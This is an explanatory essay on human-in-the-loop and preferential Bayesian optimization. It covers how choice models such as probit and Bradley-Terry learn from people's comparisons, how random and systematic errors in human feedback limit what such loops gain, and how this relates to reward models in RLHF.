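# When human feedback is too unreliable for human-in-the-loop optimization to help

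## What human-in-the-loop optimization is and what it expects of people

Human-in-the-loop optimization is a method for finding good settings for something when only a person can judge the result. A computer program shows the person some options, the person picks, ranks or rates them, and the program uses the answer to decide what to show next. Researchers have used it to adjust the sheen of simulated materials, animated smoke, photographs and the bodies of virtual characters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgements of their outputs, is a related method used at a much larger scale. All of these methods assume that people's answers come from a stable and consistent preference, but social scientists have documented exceptions since at least the 1950s. How many exceptions a loop can tolerate and still be worth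 running depends on how it works.

### One photograph

*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) describes a system that could help someone who wants to post a photograph but finds its colours dull. The system adjusts twelve parameters: brightness, contrast, saturation, and separate colour controls for the shadows, midtones and highlights. Ordinary software gives each parameter a slider, and the sliders interact, so a beginner has to try many combinations to learn what is possible.

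Here the person doesn't see the sliders. The screen shows twenty-five copies of the photograph in a five-by-five grid, each with a different combination of the twelve values, and the person clicks the best one. The grid then zooms in on finer variations around that copy. After four clicks, the round ends and the program records that the chosen setting is probably better than five others, which stand in for the rest of the grid. It updates a model of what this person likes and uses it to compute a new grid containing the best setting so far and the setting where the model predicts the largest expected improvement. The person continues until a copy looks right.

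In human-in-the-loop optimization, a system shows a person some options, the person chooses, and the system updates its model and selects new options, repeating these steps until the loop stops. Loops differ in how they carry out these stages. The person may answer with a click, a ranking or a star rating, and "choice feedback" covers all three. To explain the choices so far, the model assigns each option a number called its latent utility. A rule called the acquisition function then selects the next options.

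Koyama and colleagues tried the system on five students and one researcher, who each edited two photographs. Participants had to complete fifteen rounds, and pressed a button when they first felt satisfied. On average that took 5.36 rounds of about 15 seconds each, or about 80 seconds in total. Six people are too few to settle much. One participant never pressed the button for one of the photographs, explaining that the original had been fine to begin with. Another said they had chosen by criteria they didn't have at the start.

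Scoring a picture from one to ten is reliable only if the person knows what else is possible, and at the start of a session nobody does. *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* (Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas, 2010) explains that the scale can also drift during the session and that early examples can dominate it. Koyama and colleagues expected that asking people to compare pictures instead would avoid the worst of these problems, but their experiments did not test this.

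### From operator to target

In the 1980s, a "human in the loop" was someone who kept a machine working by making up for its weaknesses. *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), a doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, cites an experiment from that time in which a hidden operator took commands that the computer could not parse and rewrote them as valid ones. There was no doubt about what the machine was supposed to achieve.

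Computer graphics researchers reversed this because artists were spending their days tweaking parameters. *Design Galleries* (Marks, Andalman and colleagues, 1997) described two existing ways to hand some of that work to the computer. In inverse design, the user writes down a mathematical objective and the computer optimizes it, which doesn't help if nobody can say in advance what makes a picture good. In interactive evolution, the user repeatedly selects which of the computer's suggestions to explore further, which becomes unusable if each picture takes a long time to compute. The paper proposed computing a wide range of visibly different results beforehand and letting the user browse them. For the lighting of one scene, the program picked 584 lights out of 5,000 random ones, rendered them for about five hours, and arranged the pictures in nested rows of eight. The user only had to recognize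 a good picture, but the program learned nothing from the selection.

In 2007, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh argued in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* that an artist who moves a "specularity" slider up and down until a surface looks right is already optimizing, by hand, a function in the artist's own head. Their program showed the artist two images, recorded which one the artist preferred, inferred the hidden function from these choices and used it to pick the next pair. A 2010 system extended this to smoke animations with twelve parameters, showing four animations at a time. Its algorithm repeats until the animator is satisfied, where one would expect a numerical test.

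A mistake can be harder to detect when the goal is the person's own taste. A bad answer then changes the program's estimate of the goal, and there may be nothing outside the person to check the answer against. When an operator gives a bad command, by contrast, the result misses a known goal and somebody can see that it did.

### Preference, choice and judgement

It therefore matters exactly what the program observes. Ou distinguishes between preference, choice and judgement. A preference is a state of the person's mind that no one else can observe. A choice is an observable act, such as picking one picture from several. Judgement is the process that leads from preference to choice, and outside influences can affect it. A person may prefer the cooler version of the photograph and still click the warmer one because the screen is dim or the last round was full of warm pictures.

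Some economists would drop preference from this list and keep only choice. Ou, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, keeps preference, which is more or less necessary for discussing whether feedback is reliable. If preference were nothing more than choice, no choice could be wrong, and feedback could not be unreliable. Ou also allows that a person may have no preference at all. Someone looking at two nearly identical pictures may have no view about them but will still click on something if the interface requires an answer.

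### Four assumptions in one line of mathematics

Koyama and colleagues write the task as a search for the setting x* that maximizes a function g(x), where x is any combination of slider values and g(x) is how good a particular person finds the result. Nearly everything that can go wrong with human answers contradicts some assumption in this formulation.

The function has a value for every x, so the values for any two pictures either differ, and the person prefers one, or are equal, and the person is indifferent. This property, called completeness, rules out "I don't know", which differs from "they are equally good". *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared nine optimizers of this family and found that only one could represent indifference and none could represent a missing preference.

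Preferences must also be transitive to fit a numerical score g. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, then g(A) is larger than g(B) and g(B) is larger than g(C). That makes g(A) larger than g(C), so they have to prefer A to C. Ou describes an easy way to break this requirement. Someone looking only at the skin tones prefers A to B and B to C. When they see A and C side by side, they notice the sky for the first time and pick C. Each choice is sensible, but no values of g fit all three.

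g(x) also does not change over time, so a user must want the same thing in round nine as in round one. Koyama and colleagues state this assumption, but concede near the end of their paper that it does not always hold in practice. They suggest letting users discard their earlier answers. The participant who ended up with new criteria is a small example of how preferences can change during the process.

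The last assumption is that people make mistakes, but only random ones. Brochu and colleagues (2007) model the value a person responds to when choosing as f(x) + e, where f(x) is the option's real value and e is a random error drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Errors of this kind tend to cancel out. If someone picks the picture they really prefer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers to the same question is right about 84% of the time, and more repetitions bring that figure closer to 100%. But if a dim screen causes a systematic error, so that the same person picks the wrong picture 70% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong about 84% of the time, and more repetitions make a wrong result even more likely.

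These assumptions do not matter equally in practice, because the fourth tends to hide violations of the others. When a person reverses an earlier choice, they may have slipped, changed their mind, noticed the sky for the first time, or had no preference at all. Ou and colleagues observe that the usual models treat the reversal as noise, whatever the reason. The program keeps running in every case, so a violated assumption may not produce a visible error.

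### What "beneficial" means

A loop is beneficial if it compares well with an alternative on the final result, the person's satisfaction with it and the effort it took. A nice picture at the end is not enough to show this, because the picture might have been nice before the loop began, or the person might have got there faster alone. Ou uses roughly these criteria: less time spent on giving feedback, fewer rounds to a satisfactory result, and outcomes of high objective quality where the task has an objective side. There are at least four possible baselines for the comparison.

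Using a fixed default takes no effort. For a photograph, this means leaving it as the camera delivered it, and the participant who liked the original could hardly have got a better result.

In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) compared an optimizer with manual tuning. They asked 40 novice designers to tune how a virtual hand reaches for and touches objects in virtual reality. Half searched by themselves, and half followed an optimizer's proposals. The optimizer's group explored more of the design space, arrived at better designs and reported lower mental effort, but felt less creative and less in control. Whether the optimizer helped therefore depends on the measure, and Chan and colleagues recommend the method for novices where agency is not critical. The goals in this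 task were speed and accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about loops that have to learn a person's taste. Expertise may also affect the comparison, since the one self-described expert among Koyama's six participants asked to have the sliders back.

A machine can also optimize a measured objective without asking for the person's opinion. In *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*, Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024) review work on exoskeletons, motorized frames that assist walking, in which a program adjusts the device while sensors record how much energy the wearer spends. They report that optimization brought fourfold improvements in performance on the same laboratory hardware. They also call this human-in-the-loop optimization, which can be confusing because the program relies mostly on measurements of the wearer's body rather than on the wearer's judgement.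 The 

approach requires a measurable outcome. There is no obvious measure of a photograph's appeal, but many other tasks have a rough measure, and for those tasks optimizing it is a serious alternative to using unreliable human feedback.

Comparing the learned model with random selection shows how much the learning helps. If a person finds an equally good picture just as quickly when the program picks new variants at random, the model has contributed nothing. In the 2007 study by Brochu and colleagues, five people searched for a given material among 38. They needed 8.56 clicks on average when the learned model chose the new image, and 18.40 when a randomized procedure did. This is a large gain, but the experimenters gave participants a target image to match, whereas a person with a dull photograph has to decide alone what a good result looks like.

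Koyama and colleagues ran a similar comparison with simulated users who never make mistakes. Their method eventually beat randomly placed grids, but on test problems with 10, 15 and 20 parameters, the two did not differ significantly for the first four, six and ten rounds respectively. Their real participants, who worked with twelve parameters, were satisfied after about five rounds. In sessions this short, a good part of the benefit may therefore come from showing people a varied grid and remembering their best pick, and rather little from the model of their taste. This is only a suspicion, because the test problems were artificial functions.

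A loop can lose these comparisons in several ways. It may fail to converge, so that the person keeps seeing new grids that are no better than the last and eventually gives up. It may converge on something poor, with the variants growing more alike around a picture that the person could have beaten with a few minutes at the sliders. This failure is hard for the person to notice, since they never saw the better picture and may be content with the one they got. Or the loop may reach a good result that took more clicks than it was worth. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) remark that the Design Galleries work assumed the process would end in a desired solution, and that later research had rarely discussed when a human in the loop actually helps.

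### The question as Ou poses it

The stated aim of Ou's thesis is to find "the boundary for human-in-the-loop optimization systems to be beneficial", given a machine designed to be rational and a person who is only partly so. Ou asks how to ensure that users give reliable responses, and whether a system that adapts to those responses will serve the users' goals. The thesis divides the problem into six parts: which tasks suit this kind of optimization, how to measure its performance, which interface to use for collecting answers, when to stop, how the user's expertise affects the outcome, and how to tell whether person and machine are pursuing the same objective.

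Ou considers only tasks that mix taste with better and worse answers, such as summarizing a text, correcting a photograph's colours, and simplifying a three-dimensional model without spoiling its shape. This excludes matters of pure taste, such as a favourite colour, and problems with an exact mathematical solution, which a procedure can solve without anyone's opinion. Much of the feedback that people give to language models is also of this mixed kind. In a note added in 2026 to the 2022 paper on opinion measurement, Ou writes that the paper's central claim, that measuring human preferences is a problem of interface design before it is one of modelling, now matters for RLHF.

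## How a machine learns from choices, step by step

Koyama's photo program used only a few clicks to predict how much a person would like pictures they had never seen. It belongs to a family of methods called preferential Bayesian optimization. Ordinary Bayesian optimization searches for the highest point of an unknown function that takes a lot of time, money or effort to measure. It uses a probabilistic model of the function to pick the next point to test. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, include questions to people among these measurements, because too many questions annoy the user. The preferential version learns from comparisons instead of measured values. Each of the four assumptions from the previous section appears in a particular part of its formulas.

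### Before the first answer

Let x be one setting of the twelve sliders and f(x) its latent utility. Before the first click nobody knows f, but some versions of f are more plausible than others, because two copies of a photograph that differ only slightly in brightness should have almost the same utility.

A Gaussian process turns this expectation into mathematics. For every setting x it gives a normal distribution over the possible values of f(x), with a mean and a variance. It also specifies how strongly the values of any two settings go together, by a rule called the kernel. A common choice is

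k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two settings, and the lengthscale ℓ determines how quickly the connection weakens with distance. The kernel equals 1 for identical settings, 0.61 for settings one lengthscale apart and 0.01 for settings three lengthscales apart. The mean of the starting distribution, called the prior, is usually zero everywhere, so the program initially rates all settings equally.

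The prior gives every setting a single number, so the method assumes complete and transitive preferences before the person has answered anything. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, state that for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if two conditions hold. The person never prefers both a to b and b to a, and whenever they prefer a to b, then for any third option c, they also prefer a to c or c to b (or both). Transitivity follows from these two conditions. For continuous sliders, preferences must also be continuous, as Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020) note in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*.

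A designer can drop the assumption of transitivity by having the program learn a number for each pair of options instead of each option. The program then has to learn any order among the options from the data. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that this takes a lot of data, but a person rarely supplies that much.

### From values to choices

The program never observes f, so it needs a formula that connects f to clicks. The usual one goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. It uses the normally distributed errors described earlier: the person responds to f(a) plus one error and to f(b) plus another, each with standard deviation σ, and picks the option with the larger total. The difference between two independent errors has standard deviation √2·σ, which gives

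P(a chosen over b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2·σ))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It is 0.50 at z = 0, 0.84 at z = 1 and 0.98 at z = 2. If σ is 1, the person picks a 76% of the time when it is better by one unit and 98% of the time when it is better by three. People in this model pick the worse option more often when the two options are close in quality.

Statisticians call this the probit model. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani combined it with a Gaussian process in 2005, and later work has used the combination for very different purposes. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), for example, uses it to match people with the language model they would like best.

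The logistic or Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper, has almost the same shape:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(a) − f(b)) / λ))

The noise level λ has the same role as σ. The formula holds if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With λ = 1 and a difference of one unit, the person picks option a 73% of the time.

Reward models in RLHF normally use the logistic formula too, but with a neural network in place of the Gaussian process. The network scores each of two replies, and training adjusts it until the differences between the scores fit the choices people made. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe these techniques as similar to their own models for comparing objects, and say that too little attention has been paid in RLHF to whether preferences stay consistent over time.

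The choice model also contains the other two assumptions, stability and randomness. The function f has no index for the round, so it stays the same from round to round, and the error term represents randomness. *DT-PBO* (2025), which proposes a tree-based model in place of the Gaussian process, states that the standard version requires the noise to have the same variance throughout and the answers to be independent of one another. The noise's mean of zero is equally important because it rules out systematic errors.

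### Three answers about two pictures

In an example with two pictures, a and b, the program starts with two equally likely hypotheses: a is better than b by one unit, or a is worse by one unit. Under a logistic choice model with λ = 1, the person picks a with probability 0.73 if a is better and 0.27 if a is worse.

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. After one choice of a, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. After a second, they are 0.73² = 0.53 and 0.27² = 0.07, so the first hypothesis has a probability of 88% after rescaling. If the person then picks b, the first weight is multiplied by 0.27 and the second by 0.73, which cancels one of the earlier choices.

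| Choices so far | Probability that a is better |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| a | 73% |
| a, a | 88% |
| a, a, b | 73% |

After two choices of a, the model still gave a 32% chance that the next one would be b. The third answer was therefore not very surprising, and the model treats the contradiction as an ordinary mistake.

The person may have changed their mind, but neither hypothesis covers someone who preferred a at first and b later, so no sequence of answers can make a change of mind look likely. The order of the answers also has no effect, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. If someone picks a ten times and then b ten times, the model ends up giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. If the model also includes a third hypothesis, that the two pictures are equally good, and all three start out equally probable, the same twenty answers raise the third to 85%.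 In the model, a person who firmly switched looks the same as one who doesn't care, unless the designer adds something like a rule that gives recent answers more weight.

The same twenty answers could come from someone who has no view and clicks at random. Mikkola and colleagues argue that a Gaussian process handles such cases easily, because arbitrary answers leave its uncertainty high. Judging by the 85%, however, when the same pair is compared repeatedly, the model can become fairly sure that the person is indifferent, even though the person never expressed indifference.

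Without the error term, a single contradiction in a person's choices would make the calculation impossible. Benavoli and Azzimonti also describe a model for perfectly consistent people, who always choose the better option. In that model, contradictory choices rule out every hypothesis, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

The program usually estimates the noise level λ from the answers as well. If many answers contradict each other, this estimate can rise, which weakens the effect of every answer, including the careful ones. With λ = 2 instead of 1, the first choice of a would have raised the probability only to 62%.

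### From two options to many

A real loop keeps a probability distribution over a whole function f instead of over two hypotheses. The updated distribution is called the posterior. Because of the kernel, one answer also shifts the estimates for similar options that nobody has asked about.

Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this with a simulated woman called Alice and her preferred room temperature. The 16 candidate temperatures, from 10 to 25 degrees, make 120 possible pairs. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the model could not predict whether she preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it gave a probability close to 1 that she did, although she had still never compared that pair.

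Mistakes did little damage in this example. When the simulation made Alice err at random, two of her first 19 answers were wrong, and 40 comparisons again settled the question about 18 and 20 degrees. The model still did well at a noise level four times as high. But it had a considerable advantage, because the simulation generated her mistakes with the same formula the model used to interpret them.

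A second simulation removed that advantage. It gave each temperature one random disturbance, as if from a draught in the house, and kept it fixed through all 80 comparisons, so the error at each temperature always went in the same direction. The standard model, which assumes a new, independent error in each comparison, fitted the disturbances as if they were part of Alice's taste. It produced the wrong curve and understated its uncertainty. A model with one shared error per temperature avoided the problem, but to use it, a designer has to know in advance which answers share an error.

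Approximating the posterior is another source of error. The posterior has no simple bell shape, so many programs use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable f and fits a normal distribution around it. Benavoli and Azzimonti consider such symmetric approximations inaccurate because the true posterior is skewed, so they draw random samples from it instead.

### Turning ratings into comparisons

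Many interfaces collect more than one comparison per round. Suppose a person sees four pictures, A to D, and gives them 3, 4, 5 and 1 stars. A program that learns from comparisons can turn these ratings into six of them: C beats B, A and D; B beats A and D; and A beats D. In general, r options with different ratings yield r(r − 1)/2 comparisons.

The conversion discards how far apart the ratings are. B is one star ahead of A and three stars ahead of D, but both are recorded only as wins. The conversion also discards the overall level of the ratings. Ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 1 would produce the same six comparisons, although someone who gave them was less impressed by the best picture. If A and B had both received 3 stars, there would be only five comparisons, because the standard formula cannot record a tie. Some of this loss is welcome, because it can remove the drift in rating scales mentioned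 earlier.

The conversion also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The six comparisons come from only four ratings, so they are not independent. If the single star for D was a slip, three comparisons are wrong at once, but the usual formula multiplies their probabilities as if they were separate mistakes. If D is really one unit better than the other three pictures, which are equally good, the logistic model gives three separate mistakes a probability of about 2%. If each picture instead gets one random error per round, shared by all its comparisons, D comes last about 6% of the time. The program therefore underestimates how easily one slip can produce this result.

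Ou used rankings in roughly this way, with one more step. The program first fitted a Gaussian process to the rankings, then fitted a second one to the resulting utility estimates to choose the next options. This is convenient, but the second model may treat rough estimates as measurements.

### Choosing what to show next

Acquisition functions have to balance predicted value against uncertainty. The program would learn little from showing only the options with the highest predicted values, but most of the pictures would be bad if it showed only the most uncertain ones.

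Expected improvement is a widely used compromise:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f*)]

E stands for the average over the posterior, and f* is the value of the best option so far. Nobody can measure that value in a preferential loop, so Mikkola and colleagues use the highest predicted mean instead. Suppose that f* is 1.0. One candidate has a predicted value of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Their expected improvements are about 0.008 and 0.20. The second candidate scores higher because it has a real chance of being much better, and the formula subtracts nothing if it turns out worse, even though the person may have to look at a picture they dislike.

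Another approach scores the whole question at once. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, proposed the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. For two options it is

EUBO(a, b) = E[max(f(a), f(b))]

The idea is to ask the question that would be most useful if it were the last. Someone who never errs will pick the better of the two options, so a good final question is one whose better option is likely to be very good. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended the rule to more than two options and proved that it chooses the most useful final question when answers contain no errors.

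If the person's errors are logistic, the expected value of the rule's final recommendation is at most C·λ below what the best question to an error-free person would have achieved. C is about 0.28 for two options and 0.60 for four, and λ is the noise level, so the guarantee weakens in proportion to the noise. It does not cover errors that lean in one direction.

Expected improvement can fail in a comparison-based loop even when the person answers well. The current favourite cannot improve on itself, so including it in the next question adds almost nothing to the score. This is sensible in ordinary Bayesian optimization, where measuring a well-known point again adds little information. But with comparisons, the main way to find out whether a new option is better is to show it next to the favourite. Astudillo and colleagues proved that on some problems expected improvement never closes the gap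 to the best option, while EUBO's gap shrinks to zero under suitable conditions. Koyama's grid always contained the best setting so far, which should protect it from this failure.

In simulations of up to 150 questions with moderate noise, EUBO beat the other methods on all but one problem. Four options per question also worked better than two, but the simulations did not account for people getting tired of comparing pictures. EUBO and expected improvement performed similarly in the early rounds, so the choice between them probably matters little in sessions as short as Koyama's.

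### When the loop stops

The basic algorithm in the tutorial by Brochu and colleagues picks a point, records the result, updates the model and repeats. It has no rule for stopping, so someone has to add one.

In Ou's experiments, the first four rounds showed settings spread evenly over the possible range, and the optimizer chose the settings from the fifth round on. From then on, participants could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of twenty rounds. Someone who stopped after round six had seen only two rounds that the model selected. The decision to stop is also a human judgement, but the choice model has no error term for it.

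For the final answer, Astudillo and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected utility given all the data. This may not be the option the person picked last or most often, and they may never have seen it. That is an advantage if the model has correctly averaged out some of the person's mistakes. But if the person changed their mind halfway through, the recommendation may suit neither their old taste nor their new one.

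### Starting from simulated users

A prior with a mean of zero everywhere makes the first rounds inefficient, because the program has to try settings more or less blindly. Several research groups have therefore reused data from earlier users. In *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026) replace most of those users with simulated ones.

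Their framework, HOMI, creates a large population of artificial users by varying the parameters of an established model of how people perform a task. A neural network trains on these users by proposing designs and receiving a reward that depends on how close each design comes to the best one. The trained network then replaces the acquisition function when the system is used with real people. It reuses the search strategy it learned, but the estimate of each new person's results still starts from scratch.

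Liao and colleagues tested this on a keyboard floating in virtual reality, with keys 20 to 40 millimetres wide and high. They used typing data from five people to set realistic parameters for the simulation. Twelve participants then typed ten sentences with each of three optimizers, which adjusted the keys after every sentence to improve a weighted score of speed and accuracy. HOMI outperformed one of the other two optimizers in the second sentence and both in the third. All three performed similarly from about the sixth sentence, and the overall difference between them was not significant.

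Even HOMI's early lead needs some caution, because the method it beat twice relied on data from only five earlier users, and Liao and colleagues write that such methods need at least ten to be effective. Their introduction also reports that HOMI beat standard Bayesian optimization and manual adjustment, but the study with real users included neither. The comparison with standard Bayesian optimization comes from simulations.

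HOMI's keyboard study measured typing instead of asking for choices, so it needed no choice model. A version for photographs would need simulated people who choose between pictures, and the obvious way to build them is with the probit or logistic formula. The network would then get no training on people who change their minds or have no preference. HOMI has a safeguard for unfamiliar users. From the fourth round on, it gives more weight to ordinary expected improvement if a person's results look too unlike those of the simulated population. But this check compares measured scores with predicted ones, and choices provide no measured score. A change of mind can also look like a few ordinary slips.

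## Random errors and how much of them a learner can absorb

The usual choice models allow for random errors, and a learner can recover from many of them if it can ask enough questions. The number it needs depends on the error rate. Suppose a person comparing two pictures picks the worse one with the same probability ε for every pair, and each answer is independent of the others.

### What an error rate costs

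If ε is below one half, the better picture still wins most of the time, so the errors leave the order of the options intact but weaken the evidence for it. Count each vote for the better picture as +1 and each vote for the worse one as −1. The average vote is then 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 at an error rate of 0.2 and only 0.2 at an error rate of 0.4. After n answers the expected lead is n(1 − 2ε), while the random scatter around it grows with the square root of n. The number of answers needed for a given level of confidence is therefore proportional to

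4ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)²

As the error rate ε rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the numerator of this fraction only increases from 0.64 to 1, so the fraction grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Error rate | Answers needed for a majority that is right about 94% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.4 | about 60 |
| 0.45 | about 245 |

At 0.5 no number of answers is enough.

Koyama's participants were satisfied after about five rounds, and Ou's experiments stopped at twenty. Twenty answers are enough to settle four comparisons by majority vote if the error rate is 0.2, but too few to settle even one if it is 0.4.

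A program can get by with fewer answers if it stops as soon as one picture is far enough ahead. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) gives an upper limit on the average number of questions asked by a procedure that compares two options until it reaches a chosen level of certainty. For 94% certainty, the limit is 3.3 questions at an error rate of 0.2 and 35 at 0.4.

Finding the best of many options takes more comparisons. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* that the number any method needs grows in proportion to the number of options if each question can depend on earlier answers, and at least with the square of that number if all the questions are fixed in advance. This is a good reason to run a loop instead of handing out a questionnaire. Even with adaptive questions, though, the number of comparisons rises as 1/(1 − 2ε)²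 as the error rate ε approaches one half. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out exactly how many comparisons it takes to sort a long list. By their formula, sorting takes about 4.4 times as many comparisons at an error rate of 0.2 as with perfect answers, and about 43 times as many at 0.4.

These proofs treat the options as unrelated. With a Gaussian process, errors can also cancel out across neighbouring settings, even if nobody answers the same question twice. A loop with smooth sliders can therefore need fewer answers than the table suggests, though it still needs many more at 0.4 than at 0.2.

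### Estimating the error rate by asking twice

Nobody can observe ε directly, because that would require knowing the person's real preference. But a researcher can ask the same question twice. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

If a person agrees with their earlier answers 80% of the time, their error rate ε is about 0.11. Agreement is lower than accuracy because either of the two answers may be wrong. Since (1 − 2ε)² = 2 × agreement − 1, the agreement rate is enough to estimate how many answers a learner needs. At 80% agreement it needs roughly 1.7 times as many as it would without errors, and at 60% roughly 5 times as many.

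The conversion assumes that the person's preference stays the same between the two questions and that they don't remember their first answer, since people who repeat an answer from memory look more accurate than they are. It also assumes that the error rate is the same for every question. If someone is instead always right on 60% of the questions and answers the other 40% at random, their agreement is again 80%, but their average error rate is 0.2 instead of 0.11. Repeating questions doesn't help here, because all the errors are on questions the person answers at random.

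The equation has two solutions, so an agreement of 80% fits an error rate of 0.89 as well as 0.11. Only the assumption that people are usually right excludes the higher rate, and a person with a constant bias breaks that assumption. Test-retest agreement measures the reliability of answers rather than their validity. If a dim screen leads someone to pick the wrong picture every time, their answers agree perfectly and the formula gives an error rate of zero.

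*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports on two datasets of human judgements about a simulated robot hand handling a pen. In one dataset, 60% of the judgements contradicted the reward that defined the task, and in the other, 55% did. The paper treats this as very heavy noise, but random errors alone would not be expected to push the rate above 50%. It seems more likely that people were judging by a different standard from the reward.

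### How often people contradict themselves

For decades, economists have asked people the same questions repeatedly. Most of these questions are about gambles, because economists can then pay participants according to their choices. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had participants choose between lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected round. In the first part of the session, each question came up three times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of participants changed their answer to at least one question.

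The answers are more reliable than that figure suggests, because it counts people rather than answers. With an error rate of 0.11, three answers to the same question would not all agree 30% of the time. After seven such questions, more than 90% of people would have contradicted themselves at least once.

Slips are less able to explain a later part of the experiment, where the same question appeared three times in a row. Participants knew it would be repeated, but 71% of them still varied their answers. In a questionnaire, 79% said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge their bets. Some participants (29%) paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin flip determine their choice. Nearly all the reversals occurred on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

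Agranov and Ortoleva also ran three short follow-ups, each repeating a single question three times in a row. Half the participants varied their answers when the question was about lotteries with ten times the original stakes, 34% when it was about receiving money now or later, and 42% when it was about dividing money among participants. If these were independent slips at the same rate for everyone, the error rates would be about 0.21, 0.13 and 0.17. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker had people choose twice from the same options, and 28% chose differently, which implies an error rate of 0.17 under the same assumption. A learner could cope with such rates by asking a moderate number of questions, but these estimates come from only a few particular questions, and people who vary their answers to hedge are not making independent slips.

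In their literature survey *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) accept three causes of inconsistent choices: preferences change, people make mistakes, and some people want to randomize. How much each contributes is still disputed. Adeney ran an experiment to separate several explanations of why people mix their choices, and attributed most of the mixing to ordinary randomness in choice and only a little to a taste for mixtures or to incomplete preferences.

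The cause of inconsistent answers matters to an optimizer because repeating a question only helps when the inconsistency comes from mistakes. Someone who hedges between two pictures will keep splitting their answers however often they compare them. The optimizer will then score the pictures as about equally good, when the person may like them for different reasons.

People also rate films inconsistently, often giving the same film a different rating when asked again. Researchers on recommender systems call the smallest prediction error that any system can reach under these conditions the "magic barrier". If someone's ratings of one film typically scatter by half a star, a program that knows their average opinion exactly will still miss by about half a star. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) compared three recommenders using several rounds of ratings by the same users for the same items.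 The ranking of the recommenders depended on the round, so inconsistent ratings can also mislead people about which algorithm works best.

Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate items again and used the second ratings to clean the data, which made recommendations considerably more accurate. Rating everything twice is impractical, so they also studied the gains from repeating only some of the ratings. They measured accuracy as agreement with the users' other ratings, so a bias that affects all of a person's ratings would remain after the cleaning and would not show up in the test.

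### Noise between people and within one person

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separate several sources of scatter in human judgements. Suppose a group of people rate the same photographs from one to ten. Some give higher marks than others across the board, which is level noise. People may also disagree about particular photographs even if their average marks are the same, because one is unusually fond of warm skin tones and another dislikes strong contrast. This is pattern noise. Transient noise, which the book calls occasion noise, occurs when someone gives a photograph a seven in the morning and the same photograph a five in the evening.

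The book is mostly about professionals such as judges and insurance underwriters, who are supposed to reach the same verdict on the same case, so it counts all of this scatter as error. Much of it is harmless in a loop that serves one person. Comparisons remove level noise, and stable pattern noise is largely the taste that the program is meant to learn. Only transient noise belongs in ε, and it is the only part that lowers test-retest agreement. If a program pools answers from many people, as RLHF usually does, differences in taste become contradictions in the data, which can be very noisy even if each person is perfectly consistent.

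### What mistakes reveal about strength of preference

So far every pair has had the same error rate. The probit and logistic models assume instead that people err less often when the options are further apart, which makes mistakes informative. If someone always picks the better picture, their choices show the order of the pictures but not whether the gap is small or large. The same is true if they err 20% of the time on every pair. But if their errors follow the logistic model, the program can work out the gap from P, the share of the time they pick a:

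f(a) − f(b) = λ · ln(P / (1 − P))

A picture that wins 60% of the time is ahead by 0.41λ, and one that wins 95% of the time is ahead by 2.94λ, about seven times as much.

Errors of this kind are also relatively harmless, because they mostly occur where the wrong choice makes little difference. The expected loss from one choice is the gap in value between the options times the chance of picking the worse one. Under the logistic model, this loss never exceeds about 0.28λ, the constant in the two-option guarantee by Astudillo and colleagues.

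Real errors may not follow the gap in value between options. In the lottery experiment, differences in expected utility explained little of the variation in how often people reversed their choices, and the hard questions were not always the ones with the closest options. A program that used those reversals to infer how strongly people preferred an option could have been badly wrong, unless expected utility was a poor measure of what the lotteries were worth to the participants.

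### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

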